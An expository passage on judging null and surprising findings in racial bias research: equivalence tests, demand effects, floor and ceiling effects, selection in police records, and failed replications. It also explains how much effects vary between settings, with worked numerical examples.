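The first condition rules out a gap of δ or more in favour of one group, and the second rules out the same gap in favour of the other. (1.645 is the threshold for a test in one direction at the 0.05 level.) If both conditions hold, the researchers can conclude that the gap is smaller than δ in either direction. They get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

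Suppose two correspondence studies each find a callback gap of 0.5 percentage points and an overall callback rate of 8%, and both teams have set δ at 2 percentage points.

| | 500 résumés per group | 10,000 résumés per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.72 points | 0.38 points |
| p-value for a gap of zero | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| (δ − b)/s | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| (b + δ)/s | 1.46 | 6.52 |
| 90% confidence interval | −2.3 to 3.3 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
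| Equivalence test | Fails | Passes |

Both teams could truthfully write "no significant difference", but only the larger study gives evidence that the gap is small. The smaller study's interval includes the 3.2-point gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Even the larger study would fail the equivalence test if δ were one point. If the true gap is zero, a team needs about 4,000 résumés per group for a 90% chance of passing with a δ of 2 points.

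The same test gives a fairer reading of Deming and colleagues' résumé study. The study's interval, taken as a 90% interval, ran from 1.3 points against white applicants to 0.5 points in their favour, so it would pass with a δ of 1.5 points and fail with a δ of 1 point. The study is good evidence against a large gap for those jobs and names, but weak evidence against a small one.

Many published and unpublished null results are much less precise. *Is There a Publication Bias Against "Non-Significant" Racism Findings?*, a discussion on Jussim's blog, includes an account by a Boston University psychologist whose student repeated a mock-jury experiment from Nebraska. The original jurors had judged Black and Hispanic defendants more culpable than white ones. The repeat had 212 participants and used Asian, Black and white defendants. It found no significant effect of race or accent for most groups,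 and the journal that had published the original rejected it. The psychologist wondered whether reviewers had disliked the result. That is possible, but if each participant judged one defendant, there were only about 70 participants per race. Even an estimate of zero would have had a 90% interval extending 0.28 standard deviations either side, so the study could not rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

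### Participants who guess the purpose

People who realise that a study is about race or gender may try to look fair. If they succeed, a biased group of participants can produce a null however large the sample is. Suppose participants who don't guess the purpose show a difference of d, and a share g of participants guess and lean the other way by c. The average difference is then

(1 − g)d − gc.

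A study can find no bias because some participants guess its purpose and overcorrect. Suppose participants who don't guess show a difference of 0.30, and those who do guess show a difference of 0.30 in the opposite direction. The measured difference falls to 0.10 when a third of participants guess and to zero when half do. A Boston University psychologist considered this explanation for one study's result because the participants were students at a university in a very liberal state.

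The clearest sign that participants are hiding bias is a gap in how they judge the applicants that shrinks as the study's purpose becomes easier to guess. Researchers can test for this by showing some randomly chosen participants one applicant and others both, or by varying several unrelated details in some versions so that the name stands out less. They can also ask participants what they thought the study was about and compare those who guessed with those who didn't, but this is weaker evidence because the two groups may have differed in bias to begin with. Guessing can also widen the gap, if participants try to give the researchers the result they seem to want.

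### Reply rates near zero or 100%

The gap between two reply rates can't be large if almost everyone gets a reply or almost nobody does. Statisticians call the first case a ceiling effect and the second a floor effect. In the example below, employers rate every minority applicant 0.2 standard deviations too low and reply to anyone they rate above a cutoff. Only the cutoff changes from row to row.

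| Reply rate, majority applicants | Reply rate, minority applicants | Gap | Applications per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 points | 6,100 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 points | 830 |
| 8% | 5.4% | 2.6 points | 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 points | 9,100 |

With 1,000 applications per group, a study would have about a 95% chance of detecting this bias at a reply rate of 50%, but only about a 19% chance at a rate of 1%. An equivalence test doesn't solve the problem, because at a reply rate of 1% a large study could easily show that the gap is below one percentage point even though majority applicants get 1.7 times as many replies. The team therefore has to choose the margin δ with the expected reply rate in mind.

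This cause is easy to spot because the overall rate is in the results. In a vignette experiment, the equivalent sign is that most ratings are at one end of the scale, as they might be if every applicant were outstanding. Researchers can also check whether something else that ought to matter has an effect. If a much better résumé brings no more replies than a weak one, the study probably couldn't have detected the effect of a name either. A small pilot can reveal the problem while the team can still choose different jobs or applicants.

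### Bias at a later stage

A correspondence study normally ends when an employer replies, so it doesn't measure what happens at the interview. In *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) found that only 13 of more than 100 field experiments on racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring had recorded job offers. They combined 12 of these, with over 8,300 applications in total. In these experiments, trained actors applied for the jobs and attended any interviews they were offered.

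Majority applicants received 52% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 128% more job offers. Among applicants who got a callback, majority applicants were therefore about 50% more likely to be offered the job (2.28 / 1.52 = 1.50). Roughly half of the discrimination happened after the callback, which is where most studies stop.

One might have expected less bias at interviews, because the most biased employers have already screened out minority applicants by then and an interviewer learns enough about a person to rely less on stereotypes. But Quillian and colleagues point out that race is more obvious in person than in a name, and that the interviewer may not be the person who sorted the résumés.

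An earlier comparison of three such experiments concluded that discrimination was greatest at the start and then declined. Quillian and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the comparison's choice of denominator. Suppose 100 pairs of applicants ask about jobs, and in 40 cases the employer encourages both to apply. If the employer then interviews only the majority applicant in 10 of those 40 cases, the earlier method divides 10 by the original 100 and gives a rate of 10%, but the rate among the 40 pairs still under consideration is 25%.

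Quillian and colleagues also report that the amount of discrimination after the callback was uncorrelated with the amount before it. If that is right, equal callbacks give no reason to expect equal job offers. But this is also a null result, and it comes from only 12 studies. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. Some of the extra discrimination after the callback may also have come from differences between the actors, which are the usual weakness of audit studies.

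The callback data cannot reveal this problem, so a reader has to find out which decisions came after the measured one and whether the same people made them.

### Fatal shootings and the wrong probability

A study of records can also miss people who never reached the recorded decision. In *Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings*, Johnson, Tress and colleagues (2019) built a database of 917 people whom US police fatally shot in 2015 and the officers involved. They predicted the race of the person who died from facts about the civilian, the officers and the county, including each racial group's homicide rate there. With these held constant, the odds that the person was Black rather than white were 0.15. They found no evidence of anti-Black disparity across shootings, and concluded that white officers were not more likely than other officers to shoot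 minority civilians.

In *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence* (2020), Knox and Mummolo object that the data could not support the claim about white officers. The claim concerns the probability that an officer shoots a civilian, given that the civilian belongs to a minority. Everyone in the database had been shot, so Johnson and colleagues could estimate only the reverse, the probability that a civilian belonged to a minority, given that an officer shot them. For any group of officers, Bayes' rule connects the two:

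P(shot | Black) = P(Black | shot) × P(shot) / P(Black).

Here P(Black) is the share of the officers' encounters that involve Black civilians, and P(shot) is the share of all their encounters that end in a shooting. The database contained neither figure. An example with invented counts shows why they matter.

| | White officers | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with Black civilians | 10,000 | 40,000 |
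| Black civilians shot | 10 | 20 |
| Encounters with white civilians | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| White civilians shot | 45 | 30 |
| Black share of those shot | 18% | 40% |
| Shootings per 10,000 encounters with Black civilians | 10 | 5 |

The white officers in this example shoot Black civilians at twice the rate of other officers, but Black people make up a smaller share of the people they shoot than of those shot by other officers. Someone who saw only the shootings might therefore think that white officers pose less of a danger to Black civilians. If the white officers had met 20,000 Black civilians instead of 10,000, the two rates would be equal, and if they had met 40,000, their rate would be half that of other officers. The list of shootings would be identical in all three cases. The objection therefore shows that we cannot tell from this database whether police were biased, and Knox and Mummolo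 add that controlling for crime rates does not help.

The journal, *PNAS*, at first rejected the letter. According to Princeton University's *A cautionary tale about measuring racial bias in policing* (2020), the original researchers conceded that the data did not support their claim about white and Black officers, but said their findings largely stood. *PNAS* accepted the letter on appeal. The researchers issued a correction and later asked the journal to retract the article. Cesario and Johnson (2020) write in their retraction statement that they had been "careless when describing the inferences" and that commentators kept citing the article as proof that Black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot. They still defend the data and the use of their method to study the race of people police have fatally shot.

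Cesario and Johnson say they had wanted to avoid an older dispute about benchmarks. Police shoot Black Americans more often than their share of the population would predict. Most studies find no such excess when they use estimates of who commits violent crime as the benchmark, at least for the 90–95% of fatal shootings in which the person was an immediate threat. Fryer (2016) reports in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* that Black people in Houston were 4.35 times as likely as others to be involved in a police shooting relative to their share of young men. The ratio was 1.01 relative to their share of arrests for felonies and misdemeanours, and 0.87 relative to their share of felony arrests alone. But arrests are also police decisions, so if officers arrest Black people too readily, an arrest benchmark will hide some of the bias.

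Counting only deaths also leaves out people who survive being shot. *Factors associated with police shooting mortality* (Nix and Shjarback, 2021) examined records from four states and found that 45% of the people police shot and injured survived. The disparity between Black and white people was larger in nonfatal shootings than in fatal ones.

### People whom the police did not stop

Fryer tried to supply the missing comparison group for Houston. A team read reports of arrests for offences such as resisting arrest and assaulting an officer, in which police might have been justified in shooting but usually did not. With these arrests as the comparison group, and after many controls, Black suspects were 27.4% less likely to be shot at than suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The difference was not statistically significant, and Fryer says it was "measured with considerable error".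 In the abstract, he nevertheless reports "no racial differences" in shootings, a stronger claim than such an imprecise estimate can support. Fryer did find a disparity in the use of lesser force. In New York's records of street stops, officers were 53% more likely to use force on Black civilians than on white ones, and the odds were still 18% higher after controls.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that even these figures for lesser force are too low. Their argument is that if officers stop Black people for behaviour they would ignore in white people, the recorded stops of the two groups are not comparable. Suppose the true pattern is as follows:

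| | Stops | Uses of force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White civilians, serious behaviour | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Black civilians, serious behaviour | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Black civilians, minor behaviour | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Race caused 160 of the 460 uses of force against Black civilians. If those civilians had been white, officers would have used force 60 fewer times in the serious cases and would not have made the 1,000 minor stops, which led to the other 100 uses of force. But if the records don't distinguish serious from minor behaviour, they show only that officers used force in 23% of stops of Black civilians and 30% of stops of white civilians, which looks like bias against white people.

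Let b and w be the recorded rates of force for Black and white civilians, and let ρ be the share of stops of Black civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The average effect of race on force, among the Black civilians stopped, is then

b − w + ρw.

In the example, this is 0.23 − 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 8 points, which gives 160 cases in 2,000 stops.

Knox and colleagues applied this correction to roughly five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. It raised the share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that would count as discriminatory from about 10% to 39%. They took ρ to be about a third, mainly because an earlier analysis had found that past arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians. The result depends heavily on ρ. By the formula above, a ρ of 0.10 would give about 19%. Some of the unexplained stops could have causes other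 than bias, though Knox and colleagues consider their figure conservative because past arrests may themselves reflect bias.

The correction also assumes that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would not stop a minority civilian, and that force is at least as common in stops they would make regardless of race as in stops that depend on race. Its last assumption is that encounters with the two groups are comparable after accounting for the recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument, to show that the problem remains even when researchers have controlled for everything relevant.

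Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still measure bias at the later step. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to charge the suspect. The arrest may have been biased, but it happened before the prosecutor saw the file. If researchers have everything in the file that affects the decision, they can compare Black and white suspects with similar files and estimate the prosecutor's own bias. The required condition, which they call subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded features, race is unrelated to the decision the prosecutor would make on seeing the person as Black, and to the decision the prosecutor would make on seeing the person as white.

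In the invented example, a researcher who knew which stops were serious could compare 36% with 30% and correctly find a bias of 6 percentage points in those stops. But that comparison would leave out the 100 uses of force that followed minor stops. So the two sides are partly measuring different things. Gaebler and colleagues want to know how officials treat the people who reach them, while Knox and colleagues also count harm that begins with the stop.

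The two sides also disagree about how often the condition holds. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a rejoinder by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, argues that the condition requires different biases to cancel out exactly. This objection is stronger for street stops than for prosecutors' decisions. An officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the use of force, and no record captures that suspicion fully. With prosecutors, a researcher may be able to read nearly everything the prosecutor read.

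Fryer argues in his defence that raw disparities don't prove bias either. In *Reconciling Results on Racial Differences in Police Shootings*, Fryer (2018) applied other researchers' measures to the data from that study. One measure divides the probability of being Black, unarmed and shot by the probability of being white, unarmed and shot. It was 5.99 in Fryer's data and 3.28 in the study that had proposed it. Fryer's data thus had at least as much raw disparity as other data, and the disparity disappeared only when he compared the shootings with similar encounters that did not end in a shooting.

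Fryer accepts that biased police contact and reliance on police reports are weaknesses of the study. Officers may charge a Black suspect with resisting arrest for behaviour that would bring a white suspect a lesser charge. The comparison group would then include more Black suspects whom officers were unlikely to shoot. The real number of such suspects is unknown, but if there were 38 for every 100 whom officers had charged properly, equal treatment would make Black suspects look 27% less likely to be shot.

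Fryer also checked whether the result depended on why officers were at the scene, because officers have less choice about whom they meet when a dispatcher sends them to a robbery. The racial difference did not vary significantly with the type of call (p = 0.763). This is somewhat reassuring, but the subsamples were small, so this null result would also need an equivalence test.

A low hit rate is a sign of biased selection into stop records. If stops of one group turn up weapons or drugs less often, officers may be stopping that group on weaker grounds. In the New York data, Fryer found that stops of Black civilians were less likely to produce weapons or contraband but more likely to end in arrest, though arrests depend partly on what officers did after the stop. A better solution is to record the people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras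 to photograph a random sample of passing cars, then matching the number plates to police records. That would supply the missing data on drivers who were not stopped, but shootings are too rare to study this way.

### When a finding of no bias is credible

Well-supported null results can be hard to publish. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits found that null results in the TESS archive of survey experiments were far less likely to be published than strong ones. Selection can also favour null results, for example if a company publishes only the audits that clear it. If the true difference is 0.2 and each study has 127 participants, the non-significant estimates average about 0.14, so publishing only those would understate the bias.

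Pooling an archive avoids much of this selection because it includes studies that nobody wrote up. The political scientist L. J. Zigerell (2018) pooled 17 TESS experiments in which participants judged Black and white people. The 10,435 white participants showed no detectable net discrimination for or against white people. The 2,781 Black participants showed small-to-moderate net discrimination in favour of Black people. Both patterns held in studies of political candidates and in studies of workers and job applicants. Jussim quotes Zigerell's abstract in *Is There a Publication Bias Against "Non-Significant" Racism Findings?* but summarises the experiments as studies that found no racial bias and were never published. In the abstract, Zigerell says only that some of the studies had never been fully reported, and Jussim's summary leaves out the result for Black participants.

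The null result for white participants has several strengths. In a single experiment with two equal groups, 10,435 people would be enough to estimate a standardised difference to within about 0.04. Combining 17 different experiments is less precise, but it would probably still have detected a difference as large as 0.2. The same experiments also found a difference among Black participants, a much smaller sample, so the signals of race were noticeable and the answers had room to vary.

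However, white participants may have been more anxious than Black participants to appear fair, and the check can't rule that out. Participants were also judging described people, with nothing at stake, and opposite biases can cancel out to give a net result near zero. A registered report of a correspondence study would give more convincing evidence of no bias if it specified the smallest gap of interest and the results passed an equivalence test. The study should use names that employers recognise and jobs with moderate reply rates, and the same data should show that better résumés bring more replies. Even then, the finding would apply only to callbacks unless the researchers could follow some applicants through to a job offer.

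## Why a surprising finding can fail to hold

A finding that few people expected is more likely to be wrong than an expected one with the same p-value. A p-value does not reflect how plausible the effect was beforehand, so readers who rely on it alone will trust surprising findings too much.

### The probability that a significant finding is true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 unlikely ideas about bias, of which 100 are true, in studies with 35% power. They get significant results for 35 of the true ideas and for 45 (5%) of the 900 false ones. Only 35 of the 80 significant findings, or about 44%, are true.

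In general, let π be the prior probability (the chance that the idea is true, judged before the study), W the study's power and α the significance threshold. The probability that a significant finding is true is then

πW / ( πW + (1 − π)α ).

With a prior of 10%, this is 0.10 × 0.35 / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 0.035/0.080, which is the same 44%. Other priors and levels of power give the following results:

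| Prior probability | True if significant, 35% power | True if significant, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 94% |
| 25% | 70% | 84% |
| 10% | 44% | 64% |
| 2% | 13% | 25% |

The formula assumes that researchers run one planned analysis. If they can choose among several, so that 20% of false ideas reach significance, the 44% drops to 16%. With one planned analysis, the 44% rises to 61% if only a result in the predicted direction would have counted, because that halves the number of false positives. The formula also treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04. "True" here means only that the effect is not zero, so even when a finding is true, the reported effect can be much larger than the real one.

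### Whose prior to use

People who disagree about bias will choose different values of π, the probability they give an effect of being real before they see the study, so the same finding can surprise one reader and seem obvious to another. After a significant result from a study with 35% power, a reader who started at 10% should be at 44%, and one who started at 50% should be at 88%. If a replication with 90% power then finds no significant effect in the original direction, the first reader should drop to about 7% and the second to about 42%. After a second such failure, they should be at about 1% and 7%, so enough good replications will bring their estimates close together.

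Asking many people is one way to get a less personal prior. Holzmeister and colleagues ran a decision market in which the forecast chance of replication ranged from 21% to 93% across 41 experiments. But the traders had already seen the published results, so using their forecasts as priors in the formula would count the original evidence twice.

Even people who have worked on the same data may interpret it differently. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, a 2026 adversarial collaboration, reports that its results allow both relatively optimistic and relatively pessimistic interpretations.

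The same arithmetic applies to a finding of no bias. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that bias exists, and a study with 35% power finds no significant difference. The probability that there is no bias rises only from 10% to 14%, because a study with such low power would usually miss a real effect. With 90% power, the probability would rise to 51%. For a reversed bias, such as the professors' preference for Jennifer over John, π is the reader's prior for that reversal. If that prior is 10%, a significant result in that direction from a study with power close to 100% should raise the probability to about 82%.

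### What these findings often have in common

Many surprising findings about bias are interactions. Most people already have a view on whether a group faces bias, so the novel claim is often that the bias appears only under some condition or disappears under another. Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting a main effect, and a single experiment can test several interactions. An experiment that varies a leader's race, gender and behaviour has three main effects and four interactions. If none of these seven effects is real, there is still about a 30% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

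Surprising findings often come from small samples, where only a large estimate can reach significance, and large estimates attract attention. Many also rest on a single set of materials, so an oddity in those materials can be mistaken for a fact about a group.

When a replication fails, someone can nearly always find a difference between the two studies and argue that the effect depends on it. Psychologists call such a difference, when unmeasured, a hidden moderator. This explanation is sometimes right, since real effects vary between settings. But a difference that could remove an effect from the replication could also have created it in the original. The explanation is more credible if someone proposed it before seeing the new results, and more credible still if someone has tested it.

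### Black women who lead assertively

In *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* (2012), Livingston, Rosette and Washington showed 84 people a description and photograph of a senior vice president who had to deal with an underperforming employee. The executive was a Black or white man or woman. In the dominant version, the executive demanded improvement and claimed to be tough. In the communal version, the executive encouraged improvement and claimed to be caring. Participants rated how well the leader had done and how much others respected the leader, and suggested a salary. The researchers combined the answers into a status score, with these averages:

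| Leader | Dominant | Communal | Penalty for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 2.23 | 3.85 | 1.62 |
| Black women | 3.05 | 3.32 | 0.27 |
| White men | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |
| Black men | 1.97 | 4.06 | 2.09 |

White women and Black men lost status when they acted dominant, while Black women and white men lost little or none. Rosette said in Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds That Black and White Women Leaders Are Perceived Differently* (2012) that earlier research had assumed a "double jeopardy", in which a dominant Black woman would be penalized for both her race and her gender. Someone who held that view would have thought the result unlikely beforehand. Others might not have, because some existing ideas predicted a larger penalty for Black women and others a smaller one. *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger* notes that people also stereotype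 Black women as overly angry, which would suggest a larger penalty.

Each version of the story had only about ten readers. The claim that Black women escape the penalty rests on finding no bias among about 20 readers. The 95% confidence interval for their penalty runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.1 points, which is consistent with a penalty up to two thirds as large as the one for white women. The difference between the two groups of women, 1.35 points, was significant, with a p-value just under 0.04.

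*Registered Report: Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?*, a replication with 1,996 adults online, appeared in 2026 in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the original. Both Black and white women lost status when they were dominant, and so did men, so the claim that Black women escape the penalty did not hold up. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the original eight versions, they had about a 96% chance of detecting a difference between Black and white women a third as large as the original one, but only about a 35% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A small advantage for Black women therefore remains possible.

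A replication can be recorded as a failure without contradicting the original finding. FORRT's *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?*, an entry in its online atlas of replications, lists an earlier student attempt this way. The student could not get the original materials and used names without photographs. Among the 66 participants who judged a woman and correctly recalled her race, the penalty was 0.8 standard deviations larger for white women than for Black women, compared with 1.4 in the original. The 95% interval ran from about −0.2 to 1.8, so the result was compatible with both the original effect and no effect.

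The results fit poorly with the defence that attitudes changed between 2012 and 2026. If people had come to accept assertive women, the penalty for white women should have shrunk or disappeared, but it was still there. Attitudes would also have had to turn against dominant Black women and dominant white men while the penalty for white women persisted. One round of data cannot test for a change over time. According to the registered report, the study was repeated because related research had produced conflicting findings.

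Sampling error is not a fully satisfying explanation. The three-way interaction in the original study had a p-value of about 0.001. Even with seven possible tests, chance would produce a p-value that low in at least one of them less than 1% of the time. Undisclosed choices in the analysis may have contributed to the result. The photographs may have too, since a demand may seem natural from one face and harsh from another.

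### False beliefs about biology and judgements of pain

*Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, an article on pain care, summarises two studies by Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) on false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. In the first, white laypeople who strongly endorsed such beliefs rated Black people's pain lower than white people's. In the second, about half of a group of white medical students and residents held false beliefs, and those who did rated Black patients' pain lower and recommended less suitable treatment for them. The others rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients' and showed no bias in treatment.

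Lujan and DiCarlo (2024) report in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* that the medical group had 222 members. Of the first- and second-year students, 40% agreed that Black people have thicker skin.

People often cite this research as evidence that medical staff underestimate Black patients' pain. But the claim is that the racial difference in pain ratings depends on the rater's beliefs, which could be true even in a group that shows no bias on average. The researchers also did not assign beliefs at random, so people with false beliefs may have differed from the others in ways that explain their ratings.

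FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* lists one failed replication, from Holzmeister and colleagues' project. That project repeated one result per article and considered only experiments run on Mechanical Turk, so it must have repeated the study of laypeople. Its supplementary notes list the test as an interaction between two factors that varied from person to person. The replicators kept the original restrictions on who could take part and set the sample size by their two-thirds rule.

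The failed replication counts against the claim that white laypeople with more false beliefs show a larger racial difference in pain ratings. The project did not repeat the study of medical students and residents, so it doesn't affect the finding that many of them held false beliefs, and it did not test the claim about their treatment recommendations. It does make that claim less credible, because the two studies supported the same explanation and one of them has now failed to replicate.

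It also leaves open whether people in general think that Black people feel less pain. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reported such a main effect in four experiments, whose participants included nurses and nursing students. Two further experiments suggested that people were responding to a person's perceived status and hardship rather than race as such. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2016 article, so these experiments are not independent support and need their own replications.

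Before this project's data came in, some of the original researchers warned that a change in context, the Covid-19 pandemic, might affect the results. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to rate, from −3 to 3, whether the pandemic had made each finding less or more likely to replicate. The average answer was 0.04, slightly towards more likely. Forecasters clearly leaned one way for six of the 26 repeated studies, and they were right about two of those six. Across all 26, their answers had almost no correlation with the outcomes (0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.38).

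This is weak evidence about whether the pandemic had any effects, because it tests whether researchers could predict them. Still, a general decline in the quality of online participants would not easily explain why 14 other findings replicated on the same website, so a defender of the pain result needs a reason specific to pain ratings.

### Black men and perceived size

Wilson and colleagues (2017) reported that people overestimate the body size of Black men compared with white men. In their Study 7, participants did so even though the men they judged did not differ in appearance, so only the information about race could have affected the estimates. This is more surprising than a bias in judging photographs, where faces and bodies can differ in many ways. The replicators said they repeated the study because the finding was novel and important for theory.

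*Top-down racial biases in size perception* (2025) describes two registered studies with 280 participants each. The first closely repeated Study 7. In the second, residents of Israel judged Muslim Israelis, a group that people there often stereotype as threatening. Participants did not overestimate the size of Black men in the first study or of Muslim Israelis in the second.

The precision of these results depends on the design. If each participant judged men from only one group, the standard error was about 0.12 standard deviations. Each study then had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39, but could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2. The studies were more sensitive if each participant judged men from both groups. If an effect is real in both populations, two studies that each have 80% power to detect it would both miss it only 4% of the time.

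People in Israel may not share American stereotypes of Black men, so testing Israelis with Black targets could have failed for that reason alone. The replicators therefore chose a group that their Israeli participants were likely to see as threatening. But a failure in that study could mean that the effect is specific to the United States, and only the study with Black targets is direct evidence against the original finding. Neither study can show whether American stereotypes weakened after 2017. Someone who defends the original finding on the grounds that they did could measure how strongly participants associate Black men with threat, and check whether those with the strongest association still overestimate Black men's size.

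Study 7 was also only one part of the original article. The replication casts doubt on the idea that knowing a man's race is enough to make him seem larger, but it did not test judgements of real Black and white men whose appearance differs.

### Admired and disliked examples

Dasgupta and Greenwald (2001) gave students what they called a general knowledge test, in which the students chose the correct description of famous Americans. All the Black people were admired, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Colin Powell, and all the white people were notorious, such as Al Capone and the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. A control group answered questions about flowers and insects. Both groups then took an Implicit Association Test. The 18 students who had seen the famous people showed a weaker preference for white over Black than the 15 in the control group. The standardised difference was 0.94.

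The result was surprising in 2001 because most researchers thought automatic associations resisted change. By the 2020s, many other experiments had shifted them, at least briefly, and researchers expected the original finding to hold. But the original study had only 33 participants, so only a difference of about 0.7 or more could be significant. Joy-Gaba and Nosek had repeated the experiment with large samples in 2010 and found differences of 0.17 and 0.14.

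Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues ran seven preregistered experiments, with 6,953 participants in total, for *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* Dasgupta was one of the four authors. The table gives the standardised shift towards neutrality compared with a control group. The values for experiments 4, 5 and 7 come from the published averages.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change from the original | Shift |
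|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,108 | Online, with reworded instructions | 0.02 |
| 2 | 360 | Online, with the original instructions | −0.04 |
| 3 | 334 | The most admired and most disliked people, in colour photographs | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,055 | Unknown people who had done good or bad things | 0 and 0.1 |
| 5 | 983 | Different tasks that paired race with good and bad images | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 6 | 1,585 | Instructions and descriptions that mentioned race | 0.18 |
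| 7 | 1,528 | No quiz, and instructions to learn which people went with which descriptions | 0.2 and 0.4 |

None of the shifts in the first four experiments was significant. Pooling the first three, which were closest to the original, gives a shift of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12.

Kurdi and colleagues considered how changes in American society since the 1990s could have changed the effect. A less hostile climate might have made people readier to learn from positive examples of Black Americans, which would increase the effect. Or such examples might have become so familiar that people no longer noticed them, which would reduce it. Because social change could explain either a larger or a smaller effect, the actual result gave that explanation little support, so the team tested more specific versions of it.

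Some of the celebrities' reputations had changed. Before the first experiment, 244 people rated the original famous names, and the team replaced three of them because Bill Cosby and Tiger Woods were no longer admired enough and the broadcaster Howard Stern was no longer disliked enough. The third experiment used even stronger examples, but the shift was still not significant. The fourth used people nobody had heard of, to test whether participants now dismissed celebrities as exceptions, but the effect did not return.

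The fifth experiment checked whether the test could register any change in online volunteers. It could, even when the researchers simply told participants that Black faces would appear with pleasant images and white faces with unpleasant ones. This makes it hard to blame the online setting in general, though the setting may still have affected the original procedure. Joy-Gaba and Nosek compared the groups more directly and found no difference between laboratory and online participants, or between students and other adults.

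The team then suspected that the quiz drew attention to biographical details and away from the pattern linking race with reputation. In the sixth experiment, the instructions pointed to race, and a small effect appeared. In the seventh, people who learned the pattern in advance shifted more than those who had to find it themselves. Across all seven experiments, participants who could later report the pattern had shifted about twice as much as those who could not.

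That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the table. People who noticed the pattern may have been more attentive in other ways. No experiment randomly assigned participants to the original or the revised procedure. The shift in the sixth experiment was about 2.2 standard errors larger than the pooled shift in the first three, but the sixth also used faces in the Implicit Association Test, where the earlier ones used names. A reviewer suggested that participants might have responded to what the researchers seemed to want. Kurdi and colleagues replied that people's stated opinions, which are easier to control, did not shift in the same way.

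The revised procedure also tests a narrower claim. The original finding interested people because encountering admired Black people seemed to reduce bias even when nobody pointed out the pattern. The successful experiments support this only for people who attend to the pattern, and the effects are less than half the original size.

Nobody measured whether the students in the original experiment had noticed the pattern. Kurdi and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have stood out more in the 1990s, or that students may have paid closer attention because an experimenter was present, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They think the effect is more likely to have been real and then declined than to have been a false positive, because some of the 2010 results were significant. But the fall from 0.94 to about 0.15 could have happened without any change in society, because a significant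 result from a study of 33 people tends to greatly overestimate the effect (the winner's curse). Kurdi and colleagues propose repeating the original experiment in a laboratory with students and an experimenter present. That study could test their explanation directly if it also measured who noticed the pattern and randomly assigned some students to do the same task online.

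## How far one result carries to other people, places and times

A team that repeats an experiment and gets the same result has learned about its own participants, materials and year. People usually want to apply the result elsewhere, such as to a different employer, another country or the present day. How safely they can do so depends on how much the true effect varies between settings, which even a very precise average does not show.

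### An average and the spread around it

Researchers call this real variation "heterogeneity". *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity* describes it as a distribution of causal effects with a mean and a variance. Let μ be the mean of the true effects and τ their standard deviation. Larger samples do not reduce τ, because it does not include sampling error.

If the average has a standard error of s, the true effect in a new setting should fall within

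μ ± 1.96 × √( τ² + s² )

about 95% of the time, provided that true effects follow a normal curve. Suppose ten résumé studies in ten cities, each with a standard error of 1 point, find an average callback gap of 3 points, and τ is 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points, but the true gap in an eleventh city could be anywhere from −1.2 to 7.2. With 1,000 cities, the interval for the average would shrink to between 2.9 and 3.1, and the range for the next city would still be −0.9 to 6.9.

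Variation on this scale is common in psychology. McShane and colleagues cite a survey of 705 meta-analyses in which real differences between studies typically accounted for 71% of the variation in results. If those studies had about 100 participants each, τ would be about 0.31 standard deviations. With an average effect of 0.4, roughly one setting in ten would then have a true effect in the opposite direction. Projects in which every laboratory uses the same materials find less variation. McShane and colleagues regard the figures from these projects as a lower bound, because the projects remove most of the usual differences between studies.

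### Racial gaps at 108 large firms

To measure how much employers differ, researchers must send each one many applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent over 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They also varied sex, age and several other details at random.

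Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The contact rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 2.4.

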